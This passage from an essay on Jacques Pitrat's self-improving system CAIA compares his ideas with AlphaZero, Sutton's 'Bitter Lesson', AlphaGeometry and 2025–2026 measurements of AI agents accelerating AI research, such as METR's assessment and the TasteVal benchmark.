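That figure is misleading because the formula assumes that people write the code. CAIA produced its C code from rules and metarules, and Pitrat wrote at least the original ones. A few of his lines could produce many lines of C. When Starynkevitch had MACISTE print several hundred of its packets, the listing came to only 10,520 lines. Every compiler produces code that its user did not write, but nobody credits the compiler with the program's ideas. CAIA was unusual because it also compiled its own compiler and because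 some of its knowledge, such as the learned method for using rules, did not come from Pitrat. It is unclear how much of its knowledge came from elsewhere.

CAIA also depended on two programs that it had not written, the Linux operating system and the C compiler GCC. Pitrat disliked such black boxes because CAIA could not examine them. He thought he depended little on GCC, though, since CAIA used only a small part of C. Starynkevitch disagreed. He found that CAIA's code used about 80 per cent of GCC's methods for making programs faster, and estimated that CAIA would lose perhaps 30 per cent of its performance without them.

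Constraint problems suited a system that had to work on itself. Some of a researcher's tasks, such as finding symmetries or inventing test problems, are constraint problems too, so any improvement in MALICE could help with them. Inventing new rules is a different kind of task, which Pitrat compared in his slides to proving theorems in a vague language without knowing what one is supposed to find. Success on constraint problems is therefore weak evidence about whether CAIA could have gone on to do AI research in general. Prade and Haton likewise place CAIA closer to a more powerful ALICE than to a human brain.

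It is also hard to separate CAIA's progress from Pitrat's. He worked on it for more than thirty years, chose its problems and kept improving it by hand. He described this as a collaboration and hoped that CAIA would eventually carry on without him. Sabah reports that Pitrat estimated this was about a hundred years away. The limited results do not refute his plan, but a plan with such a distant goal is hard to test.

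After Pitrat died in 2019, other people continued his work. Starynkevitch had started a successor called RefPerSys, short for "Reflexive Persistent System", with contributions from two programmers in India. He published it as free software so that others could study and extend it, and planned to add one feature at a time, using each version to help generate the next. In March 2020 he described it as early work in progress. People had written most of its code, and getting the system to generate that code was still future work.

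## What AI built by others shows

Pitrat's position combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- AI systems improve when they find methods for themselves.
- The way to achieve this is explicit metaknowledge.
- People need AI's help to build much better AI.

Pitrat died in October 2019, before much of the relevant evidence existed. His former student Tristan Cazenave compared his ideas with the game program AlphaZero, and other former students and colleagues compared them with neural networks. Neither Pitrat nor his students made the comparisons below with Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and with the research agents of 2025 and 2026.

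### Programs that find their own methods

Pitrat's example of other people's work was Rolling Stone, the Sokoban program that improved most when it began to learn from its failures. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, later ran a more direct test on the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two neural networks of the same design. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The first remained better at predicting human moves, but within a day AlphaGo Zero could beat it.

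AlphaZero extended this method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. The weights start at random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 short explorations of what might follow. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far.
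2. It picks a move according to how often the search visited each one. The search has looked ahead, so its preferences are usually better than the network's first impression.
3. After the game, the training procedure moves the network's first impressions towards the search's preferences, and its forecasts towards the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

In step 3, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce, for each position,

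(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

along with a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast. For each move a, p(a) is the probability from the network and π(a) is the move's share of the search. If the network gives a move 10 per cent but the search spends 60 per cent of its visits there, training raises the 10.

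*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. After nine hours of training on chess, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million.

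Cazenave saw two of Pitrat's ideas in such programs, generality and bootstrapping. They are general because the same system is strong at many games and beats specialised programs, and they bootstrap because the network and the search improve each other. Cazenave had already used bootstrapping in Nested Monte Carlo Search, which uses random play to improve random play. At the lowest level, the program finishes a game with random moves. One level up, it tries each possible move, finishes the game at random from there, and keeps the move with the best result. Each higher level does the same but finishes the games with the level below it instead of random moves.

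AlphaZero fits only part of what Pitrat meant. It improved its play, but people had designed its network, search and training procedure, and it could not change them. DeepMind's researchers still had to work out how the program should learn, much as the designers of Rolling Stone had, but they did it once for three games, although AlphaZero trained a separate network for each.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' combined benchmark scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Other things changed in the same period, so the timing cannot prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

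### Sutton's bitter lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He said this helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that use more computation. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and added that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

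That last point is close to Pitrat's own view. Both men thought that clever researchers get in the way, and Sutton called what they should build instead "meta-methods". But Sutton meant search and learning, two methods that keep improving as computers get faster, while Pitrat wanted knowledge that would make most of the search unnecessary. On Sutton's account of chess, researchers who relied on knowledge of the game lost to those who relied on massive search, and Pitrat's 1977 program took the knowledge-based approach.

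AlphaZero complicates this because it searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, which is closer to the approach Pitrat preferred. It could search so few because it judged positions well. But it learned that judgement from millions of practice games, so Sutton can fairly cite it as support too.

In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that large language models were a good example of his lesson, since they take in so much human knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that nobody has an algorithm that can learn everything from experience alone. Go is a small, closed world, and even animals start with what evolution gave them. Karpathy regards training on human text as a practical substitute for evolution. He also pointed out that people write the text, select the examples for later training and choose the mixture of tasks for reinforcement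 learning. If he is right, researchers still do the thinking for their systems, but have moved much of it from the program to the training data.

### Explicit metaknowledge

Learned networks are the main evidence against Pitrat's approach. Their knowledge is in millions or billions of weights, almost none of which mean anything on their own. Pitrat had expected metaknowledge to make systems both general and efficient, but AlphaZero was general, at least among board games, and very strong without any written rules of strategy. Because networks learn from examples, they also avoid a difficulty he had described in 1979, that experts cannot list what they know.

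The comparison is very unequal, however, because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, while Pitrat ran CAIA on one PC. The success of networks shows that a system can do a great deal without explicit metaknowledge, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same investment in metaknowledge would have produced.

Quinqueton, who took Pitrat's course in the 1970s and later worked on machine learning, acknowledged in 2021 that neural networks dominated the field. He thought it was still hard to extract what they had learned in explicit form, and he suspected that their dominance was a temporary effect of society's demand for immediate results. Five years later, there is little sign that their dominance is fading. Language models have taken over many more tasks, including some that Pitrat would have handled with rules.

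Other former students defended explicit knowledge on different grounds. Baron and Grandbastien report that Nathalie Guin, who designs educational software, thinks metaknowledge could make current AI systems easier to explain, which matters a great deal when a program teaches. This argument doesn't depend on rules outperforming neural networks. Porcheron, who had compiled metarules in his thesis, proposed combining neural methods with symbolic ones, which use explicit statements and rules.

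Such combinations already work well. AlphaZero, for example, pairs a network with an explicit search that applies the rules of the game. A clearer case is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. A symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point or line, and the symbolic program tries again. Quinqueton gives a simple example of such a construction. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, mathematicians usually start by drawing its height. CAIA had introduced no such construction in the Saint-Exupéry problem.

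Trinh and colleagues tested their system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The symbolic program solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules of thumb for adding constructions, and 25 with the language model. The hand-written rules were a form of metaknowledge, since they specified when a construction was worth trying, but the language model's learned suggestions worked better. The language model still needed the symbolic program to prove anything reliably.

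More recent mathematics has a similar division of labour. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a symbolic program can check line by line. The explicit rules in these systems mostly define which inferences are valid. Networks now choose what to try next, a task Pitrat wanted metaknowledge to handle. Porcheron's proposal has therefore fared better than Pitrat's original plan.

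### AI's help in building AI

By 2025, AI was bootstrapping in a fairly literal sense, improving its own development in small ways. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models proposed changes to programs, and automatic tests selected the best. The system made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

The help has since become much larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks by themselves, speed up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI grouped the tasks that researchers had given to agents by how long a person would need to do them. It estimated that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in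 March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may reflect better choices of task rather than better agents. The results were also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a failure rate of 75 per cent on complex code for running models.

A high success rate does not necessarily mean faster progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR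 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview published in late November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is weaker evidence than METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, because it is one executive's opinion, whereas METR relied on benchmark scores.

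Pitrat wanted machines that could design experiments and learn from the results, not just write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 counted as twice as efficient.

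Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has not started improving faster in the same way.

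Some of the details resemble how Rolling Stone's designers dealt with a slight drop in its score. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran. It began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are metaknowledge written in plain English. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

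Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by using a model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 20 per cent followed existing recipes, 72 per cent combined known parts and 8 per cent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

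TasteVal also gave every participant a ready-made problem and a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. It is harder to test whether a model can choose a good problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers to build *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences only 77 per cent of the time.

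People had made a lot of progress in AI before AI led much of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Yet Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research and development work as late as February 2026, and 26 per cent by August, with people still supervising.

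This history counts against any reading of Pitrat's claim in which human researchers would soon get stuck. But his doubt was about creating artificial beings superior to ourselves, and Cazenave reports that he meant better than people in every domain. Nobody has built such a system, with or without AI's help, so that doubt is still untested. Researchers also had some help from machines, since no one could set billions of weights by hand, and in 2022 Anthropic was already using one model's judgements to train another. But people made the plans and used these tools to carry them out, whereas Pitrat wanted a system that would contribute to the plan.

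That kind of contribution seems to be very recent. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about the first stage of training.
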